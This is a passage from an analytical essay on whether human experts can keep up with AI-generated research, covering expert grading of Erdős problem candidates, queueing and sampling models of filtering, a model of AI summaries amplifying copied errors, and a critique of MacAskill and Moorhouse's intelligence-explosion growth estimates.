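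The screening of 700 Erdős problems shows how many candidates people may have to examine for each new result. Experts graded 200 candidate solutions, of which 13 were meaningful. Eight of the 13 were already in the literature, according to *From Solvers to Research*. That leaves five that seemed new, or four by the count in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), so the experts graded 40 to 50 candidates for each new solution. *Bolzano* (2026) describes a system that made 3,800 automated attempts at open problems, and its output also needs human assessment.

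### Trusting the filter

The obvious answer is to let machines do the sorting. *Information and Attention* quotes the economist Herbert Simon, who said in 1971 that a system saves other people's attention only "if it listens and thinks more than it speaks". A filter that reads 100,000 papers and passes on 5,000 meets this condition, but one that writes a two-page assessment of every paper probably doesn't.

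A filter that removes a fixed share of papers is only another fixed discount. To bring 100,000 papers down to the 10,000 that the experts can read, it must remove 90 percent. After five years of annual doubling, it must remove 99.7 percent. Delays can still be long if the filter only just keeps up. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) models human review as a queue in which the average time in review is 1/(μ − M) years, where μ is the number of papers people can handle in a year and M is the number that reach them. With μ = 10,000, a paper spends an average of about four days in review if the filter passes 9,900 papers a year, but 37 days if it passes 9,990.

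That model assumes the filter never rejects a genuine contribution. A real filter might reject ideas that appear only once as noise and pass on just the 1,000 common ones. The experts would read a paper on each and conclude G = 1, when the true figure was 5. They could not notice the other 4,000 ideas without looking at what the filter had rejected.

Experts can check the filter without reading everything it discards. Suppose it discards 95,000 papers, and experts read 300 of them at random without finding an idea it should have kept. They can then be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the discarded papers contain one. A sample of 300 is still enough if output grows a thousandfold. But 1 percent of 95,000 is 950 papers, which could contain almost a quarter of the 4,000 rare ideas.

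Some readers would skip the papers entirely and ask an AI system to summarise them. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models a summary that reports the majority answer to a yes-or-no question. A share s of the papers copy the answer of one AI system, and the rest are independently right with probability q. When the AI is wrong, the only correct papers are the (1 − s)q that did independent work and got it right. They form a majority only if

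s < 1 − 1/(2q)

With q = 0.8, the summary repeats the AI's mistakes once more than 37.5 percent of the papers copy the AI. If an AI referee also rejects half of the papers that disagree with it, the threshold drops to 17 percent. Kuhle suggests drawing summaries from unreviewed preprints, which restores the 37.5 percent threshold but doesn't help once copying exceeds it. The model also implies that if AI reduces the effort of checking faster than the effort of writing, readers will check a wider range of authors than before.

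### MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimates

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) compares machines and people on a much larger scale. It measures AI research effort by the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would be needed to make the same contribution. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that this effort was growing at least 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers was growing by about 4 percent. The 25 comes from multiplying a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency by a 2.5-fold rise in the computing power available to run models. At that rate, dividing the AI figure by 20 would delay a given gap by only 11 months.

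They describe AI effort as growing "600 times faster" than human effort. This is a ratio of annual growth rates (2,400 percent divided by 4 percent), so it doesn't show how much either side produces. If AI did the work of 100,000 researchers and there were 10 million human researchers, AI effort would be a hundredth of human effort, but the growth ratio would still be 600. The ratio also depends on measuring growth by the year. AI effort doubles every 2.6 months and human effort every 17.7 years, so measured by doubling time, AI effort grows about 82 times faster. The comparison also counts every improvement in hardware and software as extra AI researchers, but doesn't similarly count better tools for human researchers.

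MacAskill and Moorhouse account for duplication only when they convert effort into technological progress, using the production function with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. In their conservative scenario, AI effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort. The world gets more than 300 years of progress at the usual rate in that decade, so the average speed of progress rises roughly 30-fold. If people could absorb only one ordinary year of progress per calendar year, G would be about 30. MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry that people might not keep up, and they compare such a decade to a century in which everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

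Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (web version) calculates that a century of progress in a decade requires about 600 times the research effort. It rounds this to 1,000, then multiplies by ten to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. The resulting 10,000 is still far below ten million, so the paper considers a century of progress likely. But the result is sensitive to λ. With λ = 0.2, the average that Sequeira and Neves found, β has to fall to 0.64 for the formula to match past growth. The conservative scenario then yields only about 60 years of progress in the decade, while the aggressive scenario, with 25-fold growth every year, still yields about 270.

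The aggressive scenario depends on AI improving its own software fast enough for progress to keep accelerating. MacAskill and Moorhouse gave this a roughly even chance. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) used newer data and found such an acceleration in 49 percent of simulations.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also try logarithmic returns in a footnote, where they credit Trammell. If progress depends on the logarithm of effort and ideas never get harder to find, ten million times the effort raises productivity growth from 1.5 to 19.6 percent a year, or about 13-fold. That is still enough for a century of progress in a decade, but they acknowledge the case is no longer clear, especially if ideas do get harder to find.
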